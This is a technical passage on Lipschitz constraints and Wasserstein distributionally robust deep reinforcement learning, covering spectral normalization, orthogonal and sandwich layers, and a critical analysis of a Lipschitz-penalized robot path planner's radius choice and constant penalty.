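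With another optimizer, RMSprop, normalization raised the median score only from 103 to 105. Gogianu and colleagues left explaining this small gain to future work. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) likewise concludes that normalization's effect in reinforcement learning does not come only from smoothness, and reports that normalization interacts with optimizer settings in GANs too.

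These Atari results are discouraging for a Wasserstein guarantee. The higher-scoring agents had no cap on L, and those with a cap on every layer did poorly. Gogianu and colleagues found that three-layer networks with every layer normalized performed well once they raised the cap per layer. But raising the cap loosens the certificate quickly, since a cap of 10 on each of three layers allows a constant of 1,000.

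### Normalization in deeper critics

Deep Q-learning chooses an action by comparing one output per action, which doesn't work for continuous actions such as the torques of a robot's joints. Actor-critic methods train two networks instead. The critic is a Q-network that takes the state and the action as input, and the actor chooses the action. The actor learns by following the slope of the critic's output with respect to the action, so erratic slopes in the critic cause erratic updates to the actor.

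In *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained simulated robots from camera images, replacing the usual small networks with deeper ones built from transformer-style blocks, four in the critic and two in the actor. Performance often dropped, sometimes to almost nothing. On one of the failed tasks, the critic's training error grew and the gradients spiked sharply. Overfitting would have lowered the training error, so Bjorck and colleagues blamed unstable training.

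They then applied spectral normalization to every linear layer of both networks except the first and the last. These are the average scores over ten runs for an agent based on DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm:

| Task | Small network | Deep network | Deep network, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walker, walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Cartpole, sparse reward | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
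| Hopper, stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reacher, easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |

With another algorithm, SAC, the deep normalized network had a higher average score than the small network on all 15 tasks, though scores varied widely between runs. The two networks differ in both size and normalization. Bjorck and colleagues also report that normalization helped plain networks with four hidden layers.

Bjorck and colleagues' explanation is that limiting the critic's slope keeps the actor's gradients from exploding. Those gradients depend on the critic's slope with respect to the action. A Wasserstein bound on the next state's value depends instead on the slope with respect to the state, which they had no reason to keep small.

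Their network also lacks a useful certified constant. The first and last layers have no cap on their constants. Each block adds its input to the output of a normalized branch, so the block's constant can be as large as 1 plus the branch's. The layer normalization inside the branch can have a constant in the hundreds.

### Recent results on normalized critics

Later results are mixed on whether normalizing a critic helps, even in the environment where the agent trained. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) normalized the second hidden layer of SAC critics. This reduced the critics' tendency to underestimate values when the actor was small, but did little to improve performance. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025), normalizing the value network made no noticeable difference, but normalizing the network that compares the agent's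 behaviour with demonstrations appeared to help.

The benefit of spectral normalization may depend on the activation function. *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) normalized both the actor and the critic and compared relu with rational activations, which are ratios of polynomials with trainable coefficients. The benefit was largest for rational activations with constrained coefficients. The paper suggests that normalization helps most where activations and coefficients would otherwise grow out of control.

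Two 2026 papers report opposite results for TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, on the same task of landing a simulated spacecraft. In *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, the agent with a spectrally normalized critic failed, with a return of −970. In *POISE*, an agent with such a critic had a return of 206. The first paper also tested a walking task, where the return was 14 with spectral normalization and 5,011 with a gradient penalty on the critic.

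*POISE* normalized only the penultimate layer of each critic. The other paper says its baseline normalizes the critic as both 2021 studies did. If that meant normalizing more layers, the failure would fit what Gogianu and colleagues saw on Atari. Normalizing one layer was safe in *POISE* but had limited effect. The paper's smoothness measure (lower is smoother) fell by at most 36 per cent across six tasks. On the landing task, it was 1.53 with the normalized critic and 0.11 with the paper's own method, which regularizes the critic's curvature.

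Much recent work on critics uses other kinds of normalization, which rescale the signals inside the network instead of its matrices. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies agents that learn small corrections to an existing controller. It tested layer normalization and hyperspherical normalization, which rescales vectors to a fixed length. Without normalization in the critic, performance collapsed on both test tasks, whether or not the actor was normalized. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied similar methods to both actor and critic, which made results more consistent or better for the algorithm PPO, but not for SAC.

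*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that its agent also needed a gradually decreasing learning rate, which again points to optimization. None of these rescaling methods provides a small Lipschitz constant, because they can be as steep as a transformer's layer normalization.

### Orthogonal, Cayley and sandwich layers

Spectral normalization divides a matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most it stretches any direction, so all its singular values shrink by the same factor. If a matrix has singular values of 3 and 0.5, normalization changes them to 1 and 0.17, while a hard cap at 1 would change them to 1 and 0.5. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* compared seven ways to limit weights in transformers and found that spectral normalization and two forms of capping gave the best combination of performance and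 a controlled Lipschitz constant.

An orthogonal layer has no such imbalance because all its singular values are 1. It rotates or reflects its input without changing any distance. One way to build such a layer is the Cayley transform. Take any square matrix P, form A = P − Pᵀ, and set

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

W is orthogonal for every P, so the training algorithm can adjust P freely. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), W is a rotation by 90 degrees. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) extended the method to convolutions by applying the transform in the frequency domain.

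The drawback is the extra computation. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that the Cayley transform requires a matrix inversion and that projecting an ordinary training step back onto the orthogonal matrices requires singular value decompositions, both of which are computationally intensive. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) avoid both by dividing each column of the weight matrix by a number that depends on the column's inner products with itself and the other columns. This guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and training tends to bring the singular values close to 1.

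Orthogonal matrices don't solve the problem with |x|, however. Each matrix in the two-neuron network has only one non-zero singular value, so making it orthogonal has the same effect as dividing it by its norm. The output is again |x|/2, because limiting each matrix separately still doesn't account for the effect of relu.

The sandwich layer puts the limit on the two matrices and the activation together:

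g(x) = √2 Aᵀ Ψ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹ B x + b),

where σ is the activation, b is a fixed vector, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and the combined matrix [A B] has rows of length 1 at right angles to each other. For |x|, set A = (1, 1)/√2 and B = (1, −1)/√2 as columns, with Ψ = I and b = 0. The layer then computes relu(x) + relu(−x), and its certified constant is 1. Its first matrix, √2 B, has norm √2, which spectral normalization would have forbidden.

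*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) proves that every such layer has a constant of at most 1. It also gives a closely related parameterization that covers exactly the networks satisfying the LipSDP inequality. A training algorithm can therefore search all the networks that LipSDP would certify for a chosen L, without solving a semidefinite program at each step.

### Lipschitz-bounded policies

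*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) gives the clearest comparison of these layers in reinforcement learning. It constrains the policy network, which turns an observation into an action, but not the value function. Its constant therefore protects against false observations, not uncertain transitions. The results still show how much a cap reduces reward with each type of layer.

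In one task, the agent swings a pendulum upright and balances it. An unconstrained policy scored −153, and a policy with sandwich layers and a Lipschitz constant capped at 4 scored −157, a negligible loss. When Barbara and colleagues either delayed the observations by 0.1 seconds or applied a small adversarial attack to them, only the capped policy could keep the pendulum upright. Lowering the cap to 3 hurt performance, which they expected because the optimal policy reverses the torque abruptly at certain positions.

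In Atari Pong, the agent sees images and the score runs from −21 to 21. An unconstrained network scored 20.1.

| Layer type | Cap 10 | Cap 20 | Cap 60 | Cap 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | −19.4 | −18.7 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| AOL | −16.9 | −9.3 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| Cayley | 17.8 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 |
| Sandwich | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.6 | 20.2 |

With the Lipschitz constant capped at 20, the steepest slope Barbara and colleagues could find was 6 in the spectrally normalized networks, 12 in those with sandwich layers and 17 in those with Cayley layers. They conclude that spectral normalization restricts training to very smooth policies, none of which play well.

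This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. We wouldn't expect a network that has learned little to be steep, so the low slope may partly result from the poor score. At a cap of 100, the spectrally normalized and sandwich networks were equally steep, at about 42, but scored 14.8 and 20.2, respectively. Barbara and colleagues also observed that the spectrally normalized policies learned much more slowly. They trained every type of layer with the unconstrained network's default settings and averaged over four runs.

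The better layers also made the policy more robust. An attacker had to change the image by an average of 19.5 in Euclidean distance to make the unconstrained network lose. With a cap of 10, this average rose to 154 for Cayley layers and more than 200 for sandwich layers. With spectral normalization and a cap of 60, it was only 9.8, so that policy was easier to attack than the unconstrained one, as well as weaker.

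*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also limits the Lipschitz constant of a policy. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy an expert's actions without seeing rewards. The method limits each matrix's largest row sum of absolute values instead of its spectral norm. This sum is the matrix's Lipschitz constant when distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate. Training penalizes the product of these limits only when it exceeds the target L, so the network can use any slope up to L without penalty.

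| Task and target L | Ordinary return: uncapped → capped | Worst return under attack: uncapped → capped |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 50 | 3,340 → 3,330 | 889 → 1,094 |
| Walker, 30 | 4,378 → 4,370 | 1,394 → 2,268 |
| Humanoid, 5 | 5,399 → 5,313 | 2,348 → 3,548 |
| Cartpole, 10 | 483 → 473 | 186 → 207 |

The ordinary return hardly changed, and the return under the worst of three kinds of noise improved in all four tasks. But returns varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation above 1,500 for the walker under attack.

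Wu and colleagues also prove that the loss of return is at most a constant times L times the observation error. For a policy that chooses actions at random, this constant is the largest reward divided by (1 − γ)². In Cartpole, the largest reward is 1, so with γ = 0.99, L = 10 and an observation error of 0.1, the bound is at least 10,000. The discounted return can never exceed 100, so the only evidence for robustness in this case comes from the experiments.

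Neither study shows how much the same cap would reduce a Q-network's performance. A policy may need steeper slopes than the value function it is derived from, because the optimal action can switch abruptly where two Q-values cross.

### What a cap costs in accuracy

A capped Q-network is inaccurate wherever the true value function is steeper than the cap. Suppose the true value changes by Δ between two states a distance d apart. A network with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most Ld between them, so its errors at the two states add up to at least Δ − Ld. At one of them, the error must be at least

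(Δ − Ld)/2.

For example, suppose a robot is beside a steep drop, where the value rises from 0 to 1 over 0.1 metres, so the true slope is 10. A network with L = 2 must be wrong by at least (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4 at one end of this interval. Neither more data nor a larger network can reduce this minimum error.

When the cap is at least the true constant, this lower limit disappears. Huang and colleagues show this by placing a grid of points over the state space and putting an upward-opening cone with slope L on each, with its tip at the true value there. The lowest cone at each state gives an approximation that also has constant L. If every state is within h of a grid point, the approximation is at most 2Lh too high and never too low. A ReLU network can compute it, but the number of cones grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates.

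In Q-learning, the error can also build up because the training targets come from the network's own estimates. If each round of updates fits its targets only to within η, the final error can be as large as η/(1 − γ), which is 10η at γ = 0.9.

### Adding the approximation error to the guarantee

A lower cap reduces the Lipschitz penalty but can increase the approximation error, and both must be subtracted to get a guarantee about the true value. None of the papers cited here contains a calculation of the combined effect for a Wasserstein ball, so the following one is an illustration, not a published result.

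Suppose all the nominal mass is at the top of the edge, where the true value is 1, and the radius ε is 0.067 metres. Assume the network fits the edge as well as its cap allows. For L up to 10, its largest error is η = (1 − Ld)/2, and its estimate at the top is 1 − η. Subtracting the penalty and the error gives a guaranteed true value of

(1 − η) − εL − η = L(d − ε).

Above L = 10 the network can fit the edge exactly, and the guarantee is 1 − εL.

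| Cap L | Network's estimate | Penalty εL | Error η | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

The guarantee is best when the cap equals the true slope. It is also exact there, because the ambiguity set allows the adversary to move 67 per cent of the mass to the bottom of the edge, which leaves an expected value of 0.33. Lowering the cap from 10 to 2 reduces the penalty by 0.54 but weakens the guarantee from 0.33 to 0.07.

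With the same numbers and a cap of 2, an agent that ignored η would subtract only the penalty and report a lower bound of 0.60 − 0.13 = 0.47. This bound is false because the true worst case is 0.33.

A low cap can help when the next state is farther from the edge. If the nominal mass is 1 metre from the bottom of the edge, the exact worst case is 0.93. A cap of 10 still guarantees only 0.33, because the penalty is the same everywhere. With a cap of 2, the network can reach the correct value of 1 at that distance, and the guarantee is 1 − 0.13 − 0.40 = 0.47.

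A network that never overestimates would do better still, because there would be no error to subtract. With a cap of 2, the highest such function is the inner minimum of the exact dual with λ = 2, and it guarantees 0.87 at this point. Standard Q-learning isn't designed to find this function, because its squared loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally.

In practice, η is the hardest of these numbers to obtain. The cap is known in advance and someone has to choose ε, but η depends on the true value function, which the agent is still learning.

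## A robot path planner trained with a Lipschitz penalty

Alptürk and Renganathan used the Lipschitz bound to train an agent that guides a simulated robot to a goal without hitting obstacles, while random disturbances push it off course. During training, the agent runs LipSDP on its own Q-network and subtracts the resulting penalty from every training target.

The method comes from Alptürk's 2022 master's thesis at Lund University, *Risk Averse Path Planning Using Lipschitz Approximated Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning*. It builds on *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (Kandel and Moura, 2020), which uses Wasserstein balls to keep a Q-learning agent within safety constraints.

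### Linear motion with sampled noise

The robot's next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + w,

where x is the current state, u is the control input for the chosen action, and w is random noise. The matrices A and B are fixed, so the only uncertain part is the distribution of w. The agent has 10,000 samples of the noise, and the nominal distribution gives each of them the same probability.

This makes the ambiguity set unusually simple, with one radius for every state and action. For a given state x and action u, the dynamics shift every possible noise distribution by the same vector, Ax + Bu, which doesn't change the distance between any two of them. So if the true noise distribution is within ε of the empirical distribution of the samples, the true next-state distribution is within ε of the nominal one.

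The real noise presumably has one distribution throughout, but the robust Bellman update lets the adversary choose a new one at every step. As in the three-state example, this extra freedom can only make the worst case more pessimistic.

### Why the reward has to be smooth

The obvious reward for path planning is 1 at the goal, a negative number for a collision and 0 everywhere else. This reward jumps at the edges of the goal and the obstacles, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the penalty would be infinite for any Wasserstein radius above 0.

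Alptürk and Renganathan replaced the jumps with tanh curves. To see what this does, take the function

(1 + tanh(kz)) / 2,

where z is the distance past an edge. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its steepest slope is k/2. With k = 10, the slope is 5, and the rise from 5 to 95 per cent takes 0.29 units of distance. A sharper edge describes the task more accurately but makes the penalty larger. At k = 100 the edge is a tenth as wide and the slope is 50.

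Only the Lipschitz bound needs this smoothing. The exact worst case hardly depends on the sharpness of an edge some distance away, as in the earlier example with the millimetre-wide ramp.

Smoothing the reward may leave another jump in the value function. If a collision ends the episode, the value drops by the entire expected future return at the obstacle's boundary, because a robot just outside it can still collect rewards. A Lipschitz constant computed from the reward and the Q-network doesn't include this drop, so the bound would need a separate argument near obstacles, where the bound matters most.

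### The penalized target

The quantity at risk from noise is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. As a function of that state, it is

h(x′) = r(x′) + γ max Q⁻(x′, a′),

where Q⁻ is the target network. If the reward has constant L_r and the output for action a has a certified constant K_a, then h has a constant of at most

L_h = L_r + γ max K_a.

The training target then becomes

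y = r + γ max Q⁻(x′, a′) − εL_h.

The formula for L_h has the same form as the classical recursion for the slope of a value function, but it uses the current network's constant instead of a theoretical bound.

L_h depends on the target network, so the agent needs to recompute it only when it refreshes that network. Each refresh requires a certified constant for each action. The Q-network has two hidden layers of 150 neurons, which is small enough for LipSDP.

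L_h is fixed between refreshes, and the weight updates that fit the Q-network to its targets are not designed to reduce it. Alptürk and Renganathan's agent therefore uses the Lipschitz constant only to set the size of the penalty, not to make the learned function flatter.

The formula can also overestimate the Lipschitz constant of h, because it adds the two terms as if the reward and the future value fell fastest at the same place and in the same direction. If the reward is steep only beside an obstacle and the future value is steep only in a narrow passage, the true constant is closer to the larger term than to the sum.

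In Alptürk and Renganathan's reward function, L_r alone makes L_h at least 5. With ε = 0.067, the agent therefore subtracts a penalty of at least 0.335 from every target, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. At their discount factor of 0.9, each unit of slope in the Q-network adds another 0.06 to the penalty. If A preserves distances and L_r is exactly 5, the classical condition allows the true h to have a constant of up to 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50, which would mean a penalty of 3.35 per step. The network's certified constant could be even higher, because training does not limit it.

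### Eight inputs, two of them noisy

The noise changes only two of the Q-network's eight inputs, but LipSDP computes a constant that covers changes in all eight, including changes the noise can't produce.

Suppose the value changes by 1 per unit in the two noisy inputs and by 10 per unit in the other six. The full Euclidean constant is then just over 10, although a constant of 1 would be enough for the bound. The ratio in a trained network could be larger or smaller, and would be easy to measure.

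Deleting the first weight matrix's columns for the six unaffected inputs would remove this source of slack. Running LipSDP on the reduced network gives a constant for changes in the two noisy inputs alone, and it holds for any fixed values of the other six. Any excess over the true constant for those two inputs would come from LipSDP's own looseness. The matrix inequality also gets smaller. The reward term L_r would still keep the penalty at 0.335 or more, assuming that the steep part of the reward depends on the noisy inputs.

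### Choosing the radius from samples

Alptürk and Renganathan set the radius with a formula that needs only the number of samples N, the diameter B of the set of possible noise values, and the accepted probability α that the true distribution lies outside the ball:

ε = B √( 2 log(1/α) / N ).

The diameter B is the largest distance between any two possible values. With 10,000 samples and α = 0.05, the radius is 0.0245B, so a radius of 0.067 would correspond to a diameter of about 2.7. Halving the radius requires four times as many samples.

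They cite *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) for this formula, which that book credits to Zhao and Guan's *Data-Driven Risk-Averse Two-Stage Stochastic Program with ζ-Structure Probability Metrics* (2015). Zhao and Guan treat discrete and continuous distributions separately, and the formula is for the discrete case, which assumes that the noise can take only finitely many values, all within a bounded region. Gaussian noise meets neither condition, and its diameter is infinite. One could use the diameter of the observed samples instead, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

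The formula doesn't hold in general, even for finitely many values. If there are a million equally likely outcomes, every two of them 1 unit apart, the diameter is 1 and the formula gives a radius of 0.0245 for 10,000 samples. But those samples include at most 1 per cent of the outcomes. Turning the sample distribution into the true one therefore means moving at least 99 per cent of the probability by 1 unit, so the W1 distance is at least 0.99 for every sample.

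The formula probably goes wrong because it ignores the number of outcomes. Results of this kind often come from large-deviation theory, which describes how fast a probability shrinks as N grows towards infinity. For finite N, they usually include an extra factor that increases with the number of outcomes, and dropping it is safe only when N is large compared with that number.

#### The effect of dimension

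The appendix of Alptürk and Renganathan's paper gives a different rate that does apply to continuous noise. In d dimensions, the radius shrinks roughly like N^(−1/d). Zhao and Guan (2018), in *Data-driven risk-averse stochastic optimization with Wasserstein metric*, use this rate for general distributions in more than two dimensions. In eight dimensions, halving the radius takes 256 times as many samples, because the samples must cover a much larger space before every possible value has one nearby.

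A uniform distribution on a unit cube shows when the simpler formula fails. Turning 10,000 samples into the true distribution requires moving probability from the samples to every part of the cube, so the total distance is at least the average distance from a random point of the cube to its nearest sample. The volume of the balls around the samples sets a minimum for that average, wherever the samples are.

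| Dimensions | Radius from the formula, α = 0.05 | Smallest possible W1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| 8 | 0.069 | 0.236 |

In four and eight dimensions, the true distribution is outside the ball every time, although according to the formula it should be inside 95 per cent of the time.

Fortunately, the robot's noise moves only two inputs. In two dimensions the formula can be justified for bounded noise by another argument. Replacing one of the N samples moves 1/N of the nominal probability by at most B, which changes the W1 distance by at most B/N. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about quantities that depend only a little on each sample, then shows that W1 exceeds its average by at most

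B √( log(1/α) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − α. This is exactly half the radius from the formula, so the formula is safe whenever the average W1 distance is no larger than the other half. For the square, the average is roughly 0.01 and half the radius is 0.017. The formula therefore gives a usable radius here, even though the theorem behind it doesn't apply.

The rate in the appendix can't settle the matter, because two dimensions is a special case. *Distributionally Robust Learning* states the inequality only for d ≠ 2, while Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, states it without that exception. The known bound for d = 2 has an additional logarithmic factor. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control of Partially Observable Linear Stochastic Systems* (2022) makes a similar exception for d = 4, where the logarithmic factor appears for W2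 balls.

The rate is also hard to use in practice because it contains two constants that nobody knows for a given problem. They depend on the dimension and on how quickly the tails of the true distribution fall off. *Distributionally Robust Learning* describes the resulting radius as having no practical use for this reason, and Guo adds that the radius does not account for how the observed data are distributed.

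#### Sampling error and changes in the noise

A radius based on sample size protects only against the difference between the 10,000 samples and the distribution that produced them. If the noise changes after training, the robot needs a larger radius.

For two-dimensional Gaussian noise with independent coordinates, changing the standard deviation of each coordinate by Δ gives a W1 distance of 1.25Δ. Starting from a variance of 0.3, a radius of 0.067 covers an increase to about 0.36. Removing the noise gives a W1 distance of 0.69, about ten times the radius. So if the robot's samples came from one workshop floor and it has to work on a noticeably rougher one, a radius of this size gives no guarantee.

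For sampling error alone, however, the Wasserstein ball is much more conservative than necessary. Suppose h takes values between −1 and 1 and was chosen before the samples were seen. By Hoeffding's inequality, its average over 10,000 samples exceeds its true expectation by at most 0.024, with 95 per cent confidence. The Lipschitz penalty of 0.335 is fourteen times as large.

The comparison slightly understates the case for the penalty, because the simple calculation ignores that the agent learns h from the same samples and may fit their peculiarities. If a Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution, its bound holds for every Lipschitz function at once, including one fitted to the data.

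Other methods choose the radius to suit the decision being made. *Distributionally Robust Learning* describes robust Wasserstein profile inference, which Blanchet and co-authors introduced in 2019. This method requires the ball to contain at least one distribution for which the truly best parameters would be optimal, but not necessarily the true distribution. The smallest radius that achieves this with the chosen confidence shrinks like 1/√N in any dimension. For logistic regression, one can estimate this radius from the data. The method relies on conditions that the best parameters satisfy for a fixed loss, but in Q-learning the targets change with the network, so adapting it would take further work.

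Guo instead calibrates the radius on past cases. A model predicts a distribution and a radius for each case. Guo then measures how often the radius is too small on a separate set of cases and applies a correction that brings the failure rate down to the chosen level. This works when new cases resemble the calibration cases, but Guo warns that ordinary calibration loses its guarantee when data drift over time. In experiments on inventory and investment problems, calibration improved reliability but didn't consistently give smaller radii or better decisions.

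### Fewer collisions, more wandering

Alptürk and Renganathan tested their agents over 100,000 episodes. An episode could end at the goal or in a collision, and in some episodes the robot wandered without doing either. These are the results for the smallest and largest radius:

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.067 |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, noise covariance 0.3 | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Wandering, noise covariance 0.3 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
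| Mean reward without noise | 0.850 | 0.829 |

The larger radius prevented about one collision in six, but wandering increased by slightly more than collisions fell. If all the other episodes ended at the goal, the success rate was 93.3 per cent without the penalty and 93.1 per cent with it. The change could still be an improvement for a real robot, depending on how much worse it is to crash than to get lost. Without noise, the penalty reduced the mean reward by about 2.5 per cent.

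The fair comparison is between the two columns of the table. A comparison with a plain deep Q-learning agent looks more favourable, but most of that gain already appears at ε = 0, where the Lipschitz penalty is zero. The plain agent also had a different network architecture and number of training steps. Either could have produced the gain, so this comparison is weak evidence of Wasserstein robustness.

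Over 100,000 episodes, the drop from 6.5 to 5.5 per cent has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so it is far too large to be luck in the tests. But this only shows that the two trained networks behave differently. Networks trained with the same radius but different random seeds would also differ, and deep Q-learning is known to vary widely between runs. Attributing a one-point change to the penalty would require several training runs at each radius, to compare the change with the spread between runs.

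### What a constant penalty does to the policy

There is a more basic reason for doubt. At any moment during training, the penalty is the same for every state and every action. Call it c. The penalized Bellman equation is

Q_c(s, a) = E[ r − c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′) ].

Suppose Q solves the ordinary equation, and try Q_c = Q − c/(1 − γ). The right-hand side becomes

Q(s, a) − c − γc/(1 − γ) = Q(s, a) − c/(1 − γ),

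so the guess is correct, and because the update is a contraction, there is no other solution. In a task that never ends, the penalty therefore lowers every Q-value by c/(1 − γ) and, as in the single update described earlier, leaves the policy unchanged.

With c = 0.335 and γ = 0.9, the shift is 3.35, more than three times the reward for reaching the goal. Since c is at least 0.335, this is the smallest shift that the formula for L_h allows.

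A path-planning task does end, and this changes the result. An episode that lasts T more steps pays the penalty T times, so its discounted cost is

c (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ).

The penalty then works as a charge for each step, and a shorter episode pays less. As a simplified example, suppose the goal pays 1, all other rewards are 0, and the penalty also applies to the last step:

| Steps to the goal | Value without the penalty | Total charge | Value with the penalty |
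|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 2.18 | −1.79 |
| Never reaches it | 0 | 3.35 | −3.35 |

An agent with these values should finish quickly. Wandering becomes its worst option, and ending the episode early becomes attractive even if the ending is bad. If a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1, crashing immediately would be worth −1.34, while heading for a goal eight or more steps away would be worth at most −1.43.

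The charge should therefore reduce wandering and, if collisions end episodes, might increase collisions. Alptürk and Renganathan instead found more wandering and fewer collisions. Something else must have caused the change, and the experiment doesn't identify it.

One possible explanation is ordinary variation between training runs. Another is that the penalty affects exploration. A new network typically gives outputs near 0, while the penalized targets are mostly negative, so actions the agent has rarely tried look better than familiar ones. That could make it explore more and learn a different policy. Recomputing the constant c might also matter. Each new value can shift all the targets at once, and until the agent has finished adjusting, its errors may vary between actions. The data give no reason to prefer any of these explanations over the others.

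A control experiment could narrow them down by training the same agent with a fixed penalty of, say, 0.335 per step and no LipSDP computation, using several random seeds. If collisions and wandering changed as they did with the Lipschitz penalty, the Lipschitz constant would have mattered only by setting the size of the penalty.

The exact worst case would give the robot a reason to keep its distance from obstacles, which a uniform charge doesn't. Suppose the reward falls by 1 along a ramp of slope 5 beside an obstacle, and all the nominal probability is at a single point at least 0.2 units from the bottom of the ramp. With a radius of 0.067, the exact loss is 0.067 divided by the distance to the bottom:

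| Distance to the bottom of the ramp | Exact loss | Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.335 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.335 |

At the top of the ramp, the exact loss equals the Lipschitz penalty. Farther away, the exact loss shrinks, so a robust agent would choose a wider path around the obstacle if the detour is short enough. The Lipschitz penalty is the same per step on the wide and narrow paths, and the wide path usually takes more steps.

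## Penalizing the critic's gradient instead of using one global constant

The path planner's penalty was the same everywhere because it came from a single global constant. An alternative is to measure the critic's slope at the predicted next states. For a small radius ε, the worst-case expectation is lower than the nominal one by roughly ε times a norm of the critic's gradient, the vector of slopes along each coordinate of the state. For a neural network, a single backward pass computes this gradient.

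### The first-order formula

Suppose an adversary moves each grain of probability a short distance. The value falls fastest if every grain moves straight downhill, so the only remaining question is how to divide the budget between the grains. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, answer it for W_p balls with p strictly between 1 and infinity. In reward form, their result is

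inf over P of E_P[v] ≈ E_P̂[v] − ε ( E_P̂[ ‖∇v‖^q ] )^(1/q), where q = p/(p − 1),

with an error that shrinks faster than ε. The norm has to match the distance, so it is the sum of the absolute slopes if distance is the largest coordinate change.

Hölder's inequality shows that, to first order, no transport plan within the Wasserstein radius can lower the expected value by more than the formula gives. A plan reaches this bound if it moves the mass at each nominal point downhill by a distance proportional to ‖∇v‖^(q−1), using the full radius. For p = 2, the distance is proportional to the slope, and the formula uses the root mean square slope. As p grows, the distances become equal and the formula approaches the average slope. As p falls towards 1, the movement concentrates where the slope is steepest, and the formula approaches the largest slope at any nominal point.

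For the ramp between two plateaus, with ε = 0.4, this gives:

| Ball | 5 m and 9 m, estimate | 5 m and 9 m, exact | 9 m, estimate | 9 m, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 (limit of the formula) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| W2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.994 |
| W∞ (limit of the formula) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The theorem requires a smooth v, but rounding off the ramp's corners would hardly change these numbers. With all the mass at 9 metres, the global Lipschitz bound was 0.80, which was too pessimistic. The gradient estimate is an approximation rather than a lower bound, and its value of 1.00 is too optimistic for W1 and W2.

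### A choice between two actions

Suppose action a leads to 9 metres, on the upper plateau, and action b leads to 5.9 metres, just below the top of the ramp, and pays an extra 0.08 immediately. With ε = 0.4 and γ = 0.9:

| | Action a | Action b | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.900 | 0.935 | b |
| Uniform penalty εL | 0.720 | 0.755 | b |
| Gradient penalty | 0.900 | 0.755 | a |
| Exact worst case, W∞ | 0.900 | 0.755 | a |
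| Exact worst case, W1 | 0.828 | 0.755 | a |

The uniform penalty subtracts 0.18 from the values of both actions, whereas the gradient penalty subtracts it only from b's, because only b leads to a place where the value is steep. With the gradient penalty, the agent gives up a little expected reward to stay away from the ramp.

If b leads to 6.1 metres instead, the robot lands on the plateau, where the gradient is 0. The estimate for b jumps from 0.755 to 0.98, and the agent prefers b again. But the ramp starts 10 centimetres away, well within the radius. The exact worst case for b is 0.845 in the W∞ ball and 0.809 in the W1 ball, so a is still the better choice in both.

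The gradient at one state gives no guarantee about the states around it. For a W∞ ball, a certified local Lipschitz constant for the region within ε of the next state would provide one. In the example, this constant is 0.5 around 6.1 metres and 0 around 9 metres, which is enough to make action a the better choice. But the agent would need a new certificate for every next state in every training batch, which comes to 256 million certificates over a million updates with 256 transitions per batch.

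### When the estimate fails

For W1 balls, the estimate can be wrong however small the radius is. Bartl and colleagues give an example which, in reward form, is v(x) = −x² on the interval [−1, 1], with all the mass at 0. The gradient there is 0, so the formula gives a loss of 0. But within a W1 radius of ε, an adversary can move a share ε of the mass to an endpoint, where the value is −1, and lower the expected value by exactly ε. The correct rate for W1 is the largest drop in value per unit distance, over moves of any length from any nominal point. Under W2, the loss in this example is only ε², which becomes negligible relative to ε as the radius shrinks, consistent with the theorem.

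For a larger radius, curvature matters. If the value function curves downward, the value falls faster than the slope at the starting point suggests, and the estimate is too optimistic. If v is convex, it never drops below its tangent, so the estimate is a valid lower bound. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derives the exact second-order term. In one dimension it is

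(ε²/2) E_P̂[ v″ m² ],

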